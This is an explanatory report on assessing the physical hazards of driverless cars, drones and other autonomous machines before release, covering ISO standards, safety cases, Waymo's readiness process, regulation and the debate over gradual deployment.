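# Characterising the physical hazards of autonomous systems before deployment

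## Hazards, risk and the steps from design to release

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements without a human operator. Examples include driverless cars, drones, planetary landers and many robots. All of them have mass and speed, so a wrong decision can injure people or damage property. Before a machine goes into service, engineers try to characterise its hazards by identifying each one, stating the conditions in which it arises, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. They work from the design, simulations and track tests, and they give the machine a model of its surroundings so that it can detect danger itself. Most of the standards and laws concern road vehicles, so the car is the natural example to use.

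Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 65 miles an hour in the right-hand lane of a freeway at night. A road crew has closed the lane ahead with a slanting row of cones that directs traffic to the left, and people are working on foot some way beyond the cones. A human driver would see the first cones and merge. The car may do the same, or its software may fail to interpret the row of cones as a closure, and the car will drive between two of them and continue towards the crew. This example is invented, but driverless cars have entered closed lanes on real freeways.

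### Harm, hazard and risk

The broadest definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury to people, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. For an autonomous machine, it helps to treat a hazard as a state of the machine and its surroundings together. In the closed-lane example, the hazard is a car that cannot interpret the cones heading for a lane with people in it. The closed lane alone is not a hazard, since thousands of drivers pass it without trouble. When the car crosses the row of cones, a hazardous event has occurred, but harm may still be avoided if the car brakes or the crew jumps clear. Harm occurs if the car strikes a worker. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) traces the same chain for a pedestrian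 and adds that the hazard stays latent until the car behaves wrongly with somebody nearby.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. ISO/IEC's guide splits the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Some invented numbers show how the parts fit. Suppose a fleet passes 1,000 staffed lane closures a month, enters one in every 10,000 that it meets, and hits somebody in one entry out of five. The expected number of workers struck is then

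1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/5 = 0.02 a month,

or about one every four years. The developer can route cars away from closures, improve the recognition of cones, or make a car that has strayed stop at once, and each of these lowers a different factor. Driving more slowly reduces the severity as well.

The multiplication needs care because being in a scenario and meeting the condition that triggers the failure can be statistically dependent. ISO 21448, the main standard for driving functions that can be dangerous even without a fault, requires developers to allow for this dependence, as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic*. For example, if crews close lanes mostly at night, when the cameras see least, an error rate averaged over day and night understates the danger.

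Carmakers have long used a coarser scheme. Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, they classify each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024, *Risk Management Core*). Controllability is the ability of the driver, or of other people involved, to avoid harm. A driverless car has no driver, so in the closed lane only the workers can avoid harm, by jumping out of the way.

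Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures. On an open road it never reaches zero. Nolte and colleagues argue that developers cannot foresee every scenario, and that an overly cautious car would sacrifice the mobility people want from it. Somebody must therefore decide how much residual risk to accept. The UN and EU approval rules that they review treat a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. California also forbids "unreasonable risk", but the law firm Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026) points out that the state's rules do not define the phrase. ISO/IEC's guide warns that "safe" means protected from *recognised* hazards. A hazard that nobody has recognised is therefore missing from both the sum above and any developer's estimate of residual risk.

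The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. A developer might include freeways in the ODD but exclude staffed road closures. The car could still encounter one, because crews work wherever the road needs repair. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that safety engineers have often left such limits to human judgement, as when a pilot avoids extreme weather. A driverless machine has to enforce these limits itself. It should refuse a trip that would take it outside the ODD, and it needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event puts it outside the ODD at short notice.

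### Where the hazards come from

A broken part can create a hazard. If the forward camera fails half a mile before the cones, the software may have too little information to drive safely. Engineers know this kind of hazard best, and they commonly address it by adding a second camera and a check that detects when the first one fails.

The car can also enter the lane when every part is working. A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in what the system can perceive or decide. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the text of ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind, and machine learning is a likely source of them. The shortfall may be in capability, as when the cameras detect the cones too late at 65 miles an hour, or in the specification, as when the software detects every cone but nobody wrote down that a slanting row of them closes a lane. Rain, glare or a cone on its side may be the triggering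 condition that turns the shortfall into hazardous behaviour. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus and drove into it, because it tracked the front half and ignored the back half, which it had also detected. Adding a second camera or a second copy of the same software would not have helped.

Parts that each work correctly can still create a hazard together. ISO's example is a parking brake that comes on while the automated driving function is active. In the closed lane, one function might choose the emptiest lane while another ignores small objects so that the car does not brake for litter. Each function is sensible alone, but together they would steer the car through the cones. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) derives hazards from the ways control actions can be unsafe. Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, considers it well suited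 to dangers that arise without a failure.

Hazards can also come from misuse that a designer could have predicted. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021), a draft of the same standard, includes the case of a user who opens a door and unintentionally blocks a sensor's view. Misuse by other road users also counts, such as when a motorist moves two cones to reach an exit and leaves a gap for the next car.

Finally, the machine may be operating outside its ODD, as when a car designed for clear nights runs into fog. These categories overlap in practice. One robotaxi on Koopman and Widen's list drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. Either the zone lay outside the ODD, or the car misread a place it should have handled. The danger to people nearby is the same in both cases, but the developer needs a different remedy for each.

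The standards define "hazard" differently. ISO 26262 ties it to malfunctioning behaviour, while ISO 21448 ties it to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes how this mismatch makes several related terms ambiguous, so one company's count of hazards may not be comparable with another's.

### Known and unknown scenarios

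A scenario is a described sequence of events around the machine, which developers use as a test case. ISO 21448 divides scenarios according to whether the developer knows of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. For the freeway closure, the division looks like this:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Upright cones on a clear night; tests show that the car merges | Cones in heavy rain; tests show that the car detects them too late |
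| **Unknown** | Layouts that nobody has considered and the car would handle | Layouts that nobody has considered and that would send the car into the lane |

No example can fill the last cell, because any scenario that somebody can describe is already known. A developer therefore can't measure the unknown hazardous group directly. With the heavy rain, by contrast, a developer can find out how often closures and rain coincide, measure how often the car fails, and then change the car or keep it off freeways in the wet.

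ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), calls for statistical evidence instead. Developers expose the system to a representative sample of traffic, or vary the features of scenarios systematically or at random, to find scenarios they did not anticipate. Each one they find joins the known group, and developers can then address it. They can only infer how much remains unknown. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests sixteen methods for evaluating residual risk, but no method for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of each group reflects the number of scenarios and not their risk, so one common layout of traffic cones can pose more risk than a hundred rare ones.

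Scenarios can also change groups after release, for example when a new traffic rule or type of sign makes a harmless scenario hazardous. Developers must therefore plan before release how they will monitor cars in service. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists checking the residual risk estimated at release as one purpose of this monitoring, so the standard allows for the estimate being wrong. Koopman and Widen still read the standard as assuming that developers can make their specifications complete enough before deployment, and much of the debate about release is about whether they can.

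### From design to release

Engineers first describe on paper what the car should do, define its operational design domain (ODD), list hazards and set a limit for residual risk. Salem and colleagues note that in the EU the manufacturer must define these acceptance criteria itself. Nobody is in danger at this stage, and design changes are still cheap. But reasoning about a design can show only that the car might misread traffic cones, not how often it will.

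A developer can estimate how often the car would hit the crew by simulating the closure thousands of times with different cone spacings, rain and traffic. This puts no one at risk, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on how well the simulation models cameras, tyres and people. On a closed course, the car and cones are real, and dummies stand in for the workers. These tests carry some risk for staff but show how the actual sensors and brakes perform, though only in the layouts that somebody thought to set up. Wording in the California Code of Regulations that predates the state's 2026 revision barred manufacturers from public roads until they had tested under controlled conditions that simulated each intended ODD as closely as practicable.

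During supervised operation, the car drives among people who never agreed to take part in a test. According to the *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) for new rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the test driver must monitor the road, the vehicle and the automated system, and be able to take over immediately. The car now encounters closures as real crews lay them out, and as often as they do so. But if the driver brakes at the first cone, nobody learns whether the car would have braked at the second. California used to collect reports of every such disengagement, including precautionary ones, but stopped because the DMV found that they gave no meaningful insight into safety. It now wants reports of takeovers that respond to a "malfunction or degradation" of the system. That wording does not clearly cover a car that misreads cones when nothing is broken.

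Release is the decision to let the machine operate among people with no human ready to take over at once. It usually starts small, with a few cars on chosen streets at modest speeds. Passengers, other motorists and road crews now depend on the car, and the developer finds out what happens when no driver steps in. Expansion then adds vehicles, hours and types of road. More cars encounter more road closures, so rare failures emerge, and the public is exposed to them. Experience from earlier stages may not apply to the new conditions. For example, with the same braking force, a car needs nearly seven times the distance to stop from 65 miles an hour that it needs from 25. Some machines, such as planetary landers, cannot be released in stages because their first real landing is the mission itself.

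Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, and then without one, before it applies for commercial deployment. Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Expanding a deployment may require a modified permit, and Covington lists seven kinds of change that do, including changes to the days of operation. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. A related UN proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), combines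 virtual, track and real-world testing with monitoring after deployment.

California requires a light vehicle to cover 100,000 miles before commercial deployment. If a car meets a staffed closure every 1,000 miles, it will meet 100 closures over that distance. At the invented failure rate of one closure in 10,000, it has about a 99 percent chance of handling them all without failing, so a failure would probably not show up in the required miles.

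Some people conclude that developers should characterise hazards as fully as possible before release, using methods that do not depend on waiting for failures, because road workers have not accepted the risk and their injuries cannot be undone. Others hold that certain hazards appear only in real traffic. They favour a small release that grows with the evidence, and they also consider the harm of delay if the machines would drive better than people. People also disagree over method. Engineers can derive hazards from the design, search for failures in simulation and on tracks, or rely on the machine to map its surroundings and slow down when a scene is unfamiliar. Most would combine these methods, but they differ over how many of the unknown hazardous scenarios the combination can find before release.

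## The case for characterising hazards before release

System-safety engineers study how whole systems, including their software and operators, cause accidents. Nancy Leveson of MIT, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, holds that safety is a property of the whole system, so designers must build it in and cannot add it by testing the finished product. Philip Koopman has applied similar thinking to driverless cars. Both accept that some risk will remain, but they want a developer to be able to explain before release why it is acceptable, and a clean record over a modest number of miles is not enough to show that.

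### Why look for hazards early

Hazards are cheapest to remove before the machine is built. Leveson has long argued that engineers make most of the decisions that affect safety during early concept work, such as how far the sensors must see. A car travelling at 65 miles an hour needs about 75 metres to react and brake hard on a dry road, so it must recognise an obstacle such as a traffic cone from farther away than that. A team that works this out in the first month can buy suitable cameras instead of having to refit 2,000 finished cars or keep them off freeways. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) report in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, specified redundant braking and steering actuators while developing its base vehicles, which no software update could have supplied later. The argument is weaker for software,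 which a company can replace overnight, although engineers must then repeat the tests in case the change has broken something else.

A software fault can affect a whole fleet, because every car may run the same version, whereas a tired human who misreads a closure is only one driver. Suppose that an update leaves every car unable to recognise a new type of cone, which crews use at 2 percent of closures. The hypothetical fleet that passes 1,000 staffed closures a month would then enter about 20 closed lanes a month, up from one every ten months. A fleet a hundred times larger would enter one roughly every 20 minutes. Developers can answer that they can also stop or correct every car at once. Stopping the smaller fleet after the first entry would indeed prevent nearly all the others, but in this example that first entry would already have a 20 percent chance of injuring a worker.

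Consent is harder to reason about. Road workers never agreed to work beside driverless cars, but nobody asks their permission for human drivers either, including drunk or distracted ones. Requiring every bystander's permission would rule out all traffic. Nolte and colleagues observe that the public accepts certain risks when it sees enough benefit. The consent argument is therefore strongest where the cars benefit some people and endanger others. For example, a fleet could halve deaths among motorists and have an excellent average safety record while striking more road workers. Koopman and Widen object to judging safety by net harm alone. Loba, Graubohm and Maurer (2024), in *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes*, call for an open discussion of how much risk from prototypes society will accept. That discussion can't happen until somebody has worked out what the risk is and who would bear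 it.

When a mistake would be permanent, as a death is, delaying release has some value, but only if better information will arrive without a release, as it does from simulation and track tests. With self-driving cars, people also die in ordinary traffic during the delay, and if the cars would have saved them, those deaths are permanent too. Irreversibility therefore supports checks that are quick or that could expose a severe failure, but not an indefinite delay. The argument is strongest for machines such as planetary landers.

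Finally, a company that learns from accidents may learn too little from each one. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987 (Leveson and Turner, 1993). After an overdose in Ontario, the manufacturer suspected a switch that reported the position of a turntable, redesigned that part and announced a huge improvement in safety. Two patients in Texas then died because the software mishandled a quick correction at the keyboard. While the manufacturer was still fixing that fault, a different one caused a fatal overdose in Washington State. A hardware interlock that blocked the beam whenever the turntable was in the wrong place would have protected patients from all of these faults, and an earlier model had such protection.

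The manufacturer of the Therac-25 carried out a safety analysis before release, but it left out software errors. The case is good evidence both against relying on repairs after accidents and that an analysis done beforehand can miss the most important hazard.

### A safety case for the closed lane

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Here is a fragment of one for the freeway closure, with invented figures.

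| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car will strike at most one worker per million staffed closures that it meets. |
| Argument | The car can strike a worker only if it enters the closed lane and then fails to stop. If it enters at most 1 closed lane in 20,000, and fails to stop in at most 1 entry in 50, the claim holds. |
| Evidence on entering | In 60,000 simulated closures, the car never entered the lane. |
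| Evidence on stopping | In 150 track runs that began inside the closed lane, the car always stopped before the dummies. |

If a set of independent trials produces no failures, the true failure rate is probably below three divided by the number of trials. This gives probable upper limits of 1 in 20,000 for entering and 1 in 50 for failing to stop, which multiply to 1 in a million.

A good reviewer would still reject the fragment. The two failures may not be independent. Heavy rain could hide both the cones and the crew, and the track runs may all have been in dry weather. The simulated closures might also contain only upright cones in tidy rows. The developer would need further claims, with their own evidence, that the simulated layouts resemble real ones and that the stopping tests cover the conditions in which the car is likely to stray. Writing the argument down exposes these gaps while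 engineers can still address them. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) applies this approach to whole cases, working upwards from how well the evidence supports each claim.

UL 4600 is the best-known standard for safety cases on driverless vehicles. Underwriters Laboratories, a product-safety organisation, and the company Edge Case Research developed it and published it in 2020. The standard is voluntary and lets developers choose their own design process and technology, but it gives them long lists of prompts meant to stop them from forgetting unusual conditions. It also specifies some minimum evidence. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), a developer who claims that a car perceives its surroundings acceptably must report at least the rates of false negatives and false positives. For example, missing a cone on the freeway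 is a false negative, and detecting one that isn't there is a false positive. A car that brakes for a nonexistent cone at 65 miles an hour may be hit from behind.

Koopman and Widen point out that UL 4600 concerns the vehicle's total risk and highly recommends adding the separate risks together. A hundred hazards that each cause one death per billion miles may look negligible individually, but together they cause one death per 10 million miles, roughly eight times the average for American roads.

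The weakness is the definition of "safe". Under UL 4600, a vehicle is safe if its risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it. Koopman and Widen note that the developer, who writes the safety case, therefore also decides what "safe" means. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) notes that the standard has no pass/fail criteria for safety. A company could argue carefully that it meets a poor target. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that participants had difficulty defining when a driving system is safe enough and that none described a generally effective solution.

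### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

Waymo has published more than most companies about how it makes this decision. In 2020, when its cars had covered 74,000 miles without a driver, Webb and colleagues described separate checks on the hardware, the driving behaviour and the running of the fleet. One method uses logs of supervised drives in which the test driver took over. Waymo simulates what would have happened without the takeover, including the likely reactions of other road users. It then counts the simulated collisions by severity and compares them with a benchmark for human drivers. Webb and colleagues acknowledge a fair amount of uncertainty in both the simulated counts and the benchmark, since they have to model how people react and choose which human drivers to use for comparison.

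In Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023), the company added a method for structuring and checking its safety case. Its latest published acceptance criteria date from 2025, and Waymo was still directing readers to them in September 2026. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve. Several would bear on the closed lane:

- Engineers analyse the system for malfunctions, functional insufficiencies, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse, and set risk targets for the causes they find.
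- They compare the car's predicted compliance with traffic rules against set targets.
- They review how it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists and other people without a vehicle around them.
- They check for improper stops, including those near high-speed routes. A car that halts in a live lane because it cannot interpret the cones has avoided the crew but created another hazard.
- They look for scenarios with a high potential for injury, and track how often new ones turn up.

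Engineers use the discovery rate to gauge how many hazardous scenarios remain unknown. If they keep finding new ways for the car to injure someone, many more probably remain. A falling rate is encouraging, but it may also mean that they are searching the same places again.

At Waymo, the specialists responsible for each method report to a steering committee of senior managers. The committee makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can approve a release but limit its total mileage, its locations or how quickly the software spreads through the fleet. Waymo therefore uses gradual release as one of its protective measures, after analysis has shown that the predicted risk is acceptable.

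Outsiders can learn what Waymo examines but not how well the car must perform. Favarò and colleagues publish no targets, and say that industry and regulators must first agree on suitable metrics. They also say that nobody can yet combine all the sources of risk into a single figure, so managers use judgement to weigh the twelve results. The criteria have no formal order of priority, although a single event has blocked a deployment. Waymo had to recall cars in 2025 and 2026, so the process does not catch every fault. The published material does not show whether the analysis missed the recalled faults or the targets were too lenient to rule them out.

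Koopman's position is less restrictive than it can sound in debate. He accepts that a developer will have to decide on release without conclusive statistics. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), which he wrote with Michael Wagner, would allow release despite that uncertainty, but requires practicable testing, rigorous engineering, a good safety culture and a commitment to close monitoring in service.

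### A worked figure for drones

Drone regulators publish a numerical safety target. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation regulators, maintains the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). Before a flight, the operator considers the drone's size and speed and how many people live beneath its route.

Suppose that a drone crashes 0.0001 times per flight hour, or once in 10,000 hours. It flies over a district with 500 people per square kilometre, and a crash endangers everyone within 20 square metres. A square kilometre contains a million square metres, so the average number of people in the impact area is

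500 ÷ 1,000,000 × 20 = 0.01.

Multiplying by the crash rate gives

0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001 people struck per flight hour,

or one person per million flight hours. SORA's target for people on the ground is no more than one *death* per million flight hours. If every strike is fatal, the operation only just meets the target. If half the strikes are fatal, it has a margin of two.

Over a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, the same drone would strike ten people per million hours. The operator could choose another route, fly a more reliable drone, or fit a parachute to make an impact less severe.

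The result is only as accurate as its inputs. An average of 500 people per square kilometre is misleading if the route crosses a full football ground. The crash rate is even harder to establish, since an operator would need tens of thousands of flight hours to demonstrate it directly. The sum also leaves out hazards other than a crash, such as a drone landing under full control on a child its camera failed to detect. SORA therefore also calls for evidence about design, maintenance, training and procedures, and for more of it as the danger to people below increases.

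### What the law required in late 2026

Nolte and colleagues contrast the European system, in which a manufacturer must obtain approval before selling an automated vehicle, with American self-certification, in which manufacturers declare that their vehicles comply. EU Regulation 2022/1426, in force since 2022, covers the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It specifies the safety management system a manufacturer must have and the criteria for assessing whether the safety concept addresses the relevant scenarios, hazards and risks. Authorities also assess the validation results, particularly those from simulation. Manufacturers set the acceptance criteria, for which the regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Nolte and colleagues find that the regulation defines "unreasonable risk" but not "risk" or "safety".

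The UN rules for self-driving cars adopted in June 2026 were not yet binding in early December. UN News reported that manufacturers must show that a driving system matches or exceeds a competent human driver, and that their test environments are credible. Representatives at the UN vehicle forum heard that the draft rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One version of the rules belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which countries recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect after that period unless more than a fifth of them object. The other version belongs to a 1998 agreement, whose parties include the United States, Canada and China. That agreement has no mutual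 recognition, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, and each country must still bring the rules into its own law.

Britain has passed a law on automated vehicles but has not finished putting it into effect. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) gives ministers power to authorise vehicles for automated use, and to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. A vehicle needs technical approval and then authorisation to drive itself, and regulators continue to supervise it in use, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The Act sets a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Bourne's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2026) reports that the government was still working out what this means in practice, and consulted on ten safety principles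 until 9 September 2026. The law firm CMS, in its own *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the authorisation scheme in the second half of 2027. The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services has been in force since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026).

The European Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies to robots in factories and warehouses from 20 January 2027, and an older directive applies until then. The regulation requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks before they sell it, including foreseeable hazards from changes in its behaviour after sale. An outside body must examine certain machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and keep changing their own behaviour. The regulation doesn't cover ordinary road vehicles, which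 have their own approval rules.

California is stricter than the US federal system. Its DMV requires the test miles and safety case described earlier, and approves the particular vehicle and ODD. For companies that want to carry the public, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also reviews passenger safety. According to a Waymo filing, the DMV approved an amendment to the company's deployment in November 2025. On 14 August 2026, the CPUC approved additional procedures that Waymo had filed in January, covering unaccompanied children and rider safety when the service breaks down (CPUC, 2026).

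Most of these laws require the manufacturer to submit an argument and an authority to judge it. How well this works depends largely on whether officials have the expertise to find the flaw in an argument like the one about the cones. Nolte and colleagues list that expertise among the main challenges of regulating before release.

### Objections

Leveson is also a sharp critic of safety cases. In a 2011 paper on their use in certification, she warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board, supports her warning. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, and that the people involved had assumed all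 along that an aircraft type with about 30 years of service was safe.

Waymo responds by separating the roles. Favarò and colleagues explain that the team that writes the safety case is independent of the people who developed and run the methods it describes, and that another internal reviewer checks the result for bias. This should help, but everyone involved still works for Waymo. The company has also brought in TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification firm. Waymo (2025) reports that the auditors reviewed its documents, interviewed staff and confirmed that its safety case programme followed two sets of industry guidance. The audit is evidence that Waymo manages its safety case properly, but not that the cars' residual risk is acceptable.

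The German research project UNICARagil gave outsiders a larger role. A certification agency accompanied the tests of four prototypes, reviewed the safety work and recommended for or against each stage of release. The stages ran from human drivers at walking pace to a public demonstration on a test track. Loba and colleagues report that the process improved communication about risk and exposed conflicts in the design. Driving on a test track is much easier than driving in a city, so the result shows that the arrangement is workable but not that it would catch a subtle fault in a commercial fleet. Leveson herself proposes that analysts try to show that the system is *un*safe. In the freeway example, a team would look for a cone layout that sends the car into the lane. Her criticism is about who makes the argument and what they are looking for, and she still wants the hazard analysis done early.

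The other objection is that requirements before release may protect companies that are already on the road. California's mileage requirement is not much of a barrier for cars, since five cars driving 100 miles a day cover 50,000 miles in 100 days. Simulators, safety staff and audited management systems are the expensive items, and they cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Favarò and colleagues also say that results from earlier releases can help a company calibrate its approval process, and a newcomer has no such results. In *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo hopes that its approach will guide industry practice and regulation. Its method may well be the best available, but the market leader would then be shaping the test that its competitors have to pass.

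Defenders of these rules reply that newcomers can look for cheaper evidence, because the rules set goals and leave the method open. This argument is only partly convincing, because open-ended goals also make approval less predictable, and a large company can better afford a long dispute with the regulator. Mutual recognition under the UN regulation should help newcomers more, since one approval would open many national markets.

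It is better to demand evidence in proportion to the danger, as SORA does for drones. A start-up with ten slow shuttles on a few streets would have less to prove than a company sending 1,000 cars onto freeways. But the start-up would still need to show fully how its cars handle a closed lane before sending even one onto a freeway, because a small company's car is just as dangerous to the crew behind the cones.

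## The case for gradual release and learning in operation

Supporters of gradual release also want analysis and testing first, but they expect both to miss some hazards. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. Its engineers accept in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) that they know of no method guaranteed to find every hazard. They add that traffic may change after release, partly because of the automated cars. Motorway crews, for example, might notice that driverless cars are cautious and start to set out fewer cones. If some hazards will appear only in use, a developer who keeps testing only delays finding them. If the cars already drive better than people, the delay also leads to deaths that the cars would have prevented.

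### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated that cost in 2017. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* compares a policy of allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies that hold out for 75 or 90 percent. Leaving aside changes in how much people drive, the lives saved in a year equal

deaths without automated cars × their share of all miles × their reduction in risk per mile.

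If 40,000 people would otherwise die, cars that cover 10 percent of the miles and are 10 percent safer would save 400 of them. Cars that cover 80 percent of the miles and are 90 percent safer would save 28,800.

The model does not predict how quickly the cars will spread or improve. As Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain, its users supply those figures, along with the growth of travel, the safety of ordinary cars and whether owners can upgrade older automated ones. The researchers tried 500 possible futures. The 10 percent policy saved more lives in the short term in nearly all of them, and in the long term in every one. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two cases in detail:

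| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to make |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

On these assumptions, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and says that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

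### What the result depends on

In a simplified version of the model, 40,000 people a year would die without automated cars, adoption and safety rise in straight lines between RAND's figures, and every automated car receives each improvement. Early release then saves 840,000 lives by 2070 and late release saves 430,000, close to RAND's ratio of two to one. If the early cars had stayed 10 percent safer than human drivers, they would have saved only 96,000 lives, so improvement after release accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the benefit of early release.

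Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

| Assumption | Early release | Waiting for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 840,000 | 430,000 |
| Cars become 90% safer by 2025, even without wide release | 860,000 | 860,000 |
| Early crashes freeze adoption and improvement from 2025 to 2040 | 440,000 | 430,000 |
| Early cars start out 10% *more* dangerous than people | 830,000 | 430,000 |

If developers can improve the cars quickly without selling them widely, waiting does no harm. RAND considers such improvement implausible because it expects the software to learn mainly from miles on varied roads. Waymo's record since then casts some doubt on RAND's view. Streetsblog SF's *Driverless cars could save tens of thousands of lives* (2026) reports the company's claim that its cars are roughly 8 to 12 times safer than human drivers, and Waymo's fleet covers a tiny fraction of American miles.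 If the claim is right, a company can get close to RAND's strictest threshold without mass adoption. That weakens the case for selling barely better cars to everyone, but it is consistent with a small release, since Waymo learned partly by running cars with nobody at the wheel.

In this simple version, only a severe backlash would cancel the advantage of early release. Kalra herself warns that one crash could halt the industry, and thinks the right threshold probably lies between slightly better than people and nearly perfect. So far the damage has been narrower. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and General Motors later stopped funding the service, but Waymo kept expanding. That is only one case, and a crash that killed several people might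 turn the public against every company.

The last row of the table poses a problem for supporters of early release, because if later improvement is certain enough, the arithmetic favours releasing cars that are worse than human drivers. Kalra and Groves do not propose this, but their total does not rule it out. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object that such a policy puts today's road users at greater risk for the benefit of future ones. They also question what a 10 percent improvement would mean. All of it might come from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, while the automated driver is more dangerous than a person driving the same car.

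The lives lost to delay are a good argument against demanding near-perfection, but a weaker reason to skip a particular check. At the earlier example's 28,800 lives a year, a one-month nationwide delay would lose 2,400 lives. But a month spent testing cone layouts before 20 cars enter the freeway delays only those 20 cars, and almost no lives depend on them yet.

### How a fleet learns

A developer begins with a few cars in a small area. Waymo takes a small fleet, closed to the public, to a new city. Specialists first drive the cars manually, then supervise them as they drive themselves, while engineers test the software in a virtual copy of the city. The company credits rain testing in Miami with helping it carry passengers in wet weather in California and Phoenix. To learn about difficult conditions this way, a developer has to visit while they occur.

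Starting small limits the harm a fault can do before anyone reacts. Suppose that 20 driverless cars each cover 100 freeway miles a day and meet a staffed lane closure every 1,000 miles, and that a fault sends them into the closed lane at one closure in every 100. The first entry would come after about 50 days. If the company then took a week to respond, another entry during that week would be unlikely, whereas a fleet of 2,000 cars with the same fault would enter about 14 closed lanes. However, the small fleet would need about 14 years to reveal a fault that appears at one closure in 10,000. Each expansion can therefore reveal rarer faults, and the company needs to be ready to respond to them every time.

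Employees usually ride before the public. In downtown Phoenix, Waymo carried employees first, then invited testers, then everyone, according to The Robot Report. Waymo announced driverless freeway trips for employees in *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) and opened them to the public almost two years later. Employees can describe a strange manoeuvre in useful detail, and they have agreed to be in the car. Employee testing works only if they feel free to report bad news and travel at the hours when road crews close lanes. It does not protect those crews, who are exposed to the same car whether an employee or a member of the public is riding in it.

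The car must also record what went wrong. Reichenbächer and colleagues list events that can trigger a recording, such as an emergency reaction by the system, an unexpected takeover by the driver, or a stop because the car could not safely continue. A car that drives smoothly between two cones because it detects nothing unusual would trigger none of these. A person has to notice the error, which is why the field safety programme in Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework* (2020) takes reports from employees, riders and the public. The federal reporting order covers certain crashes, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), so it may not cover a harmless trip through a closed lane.

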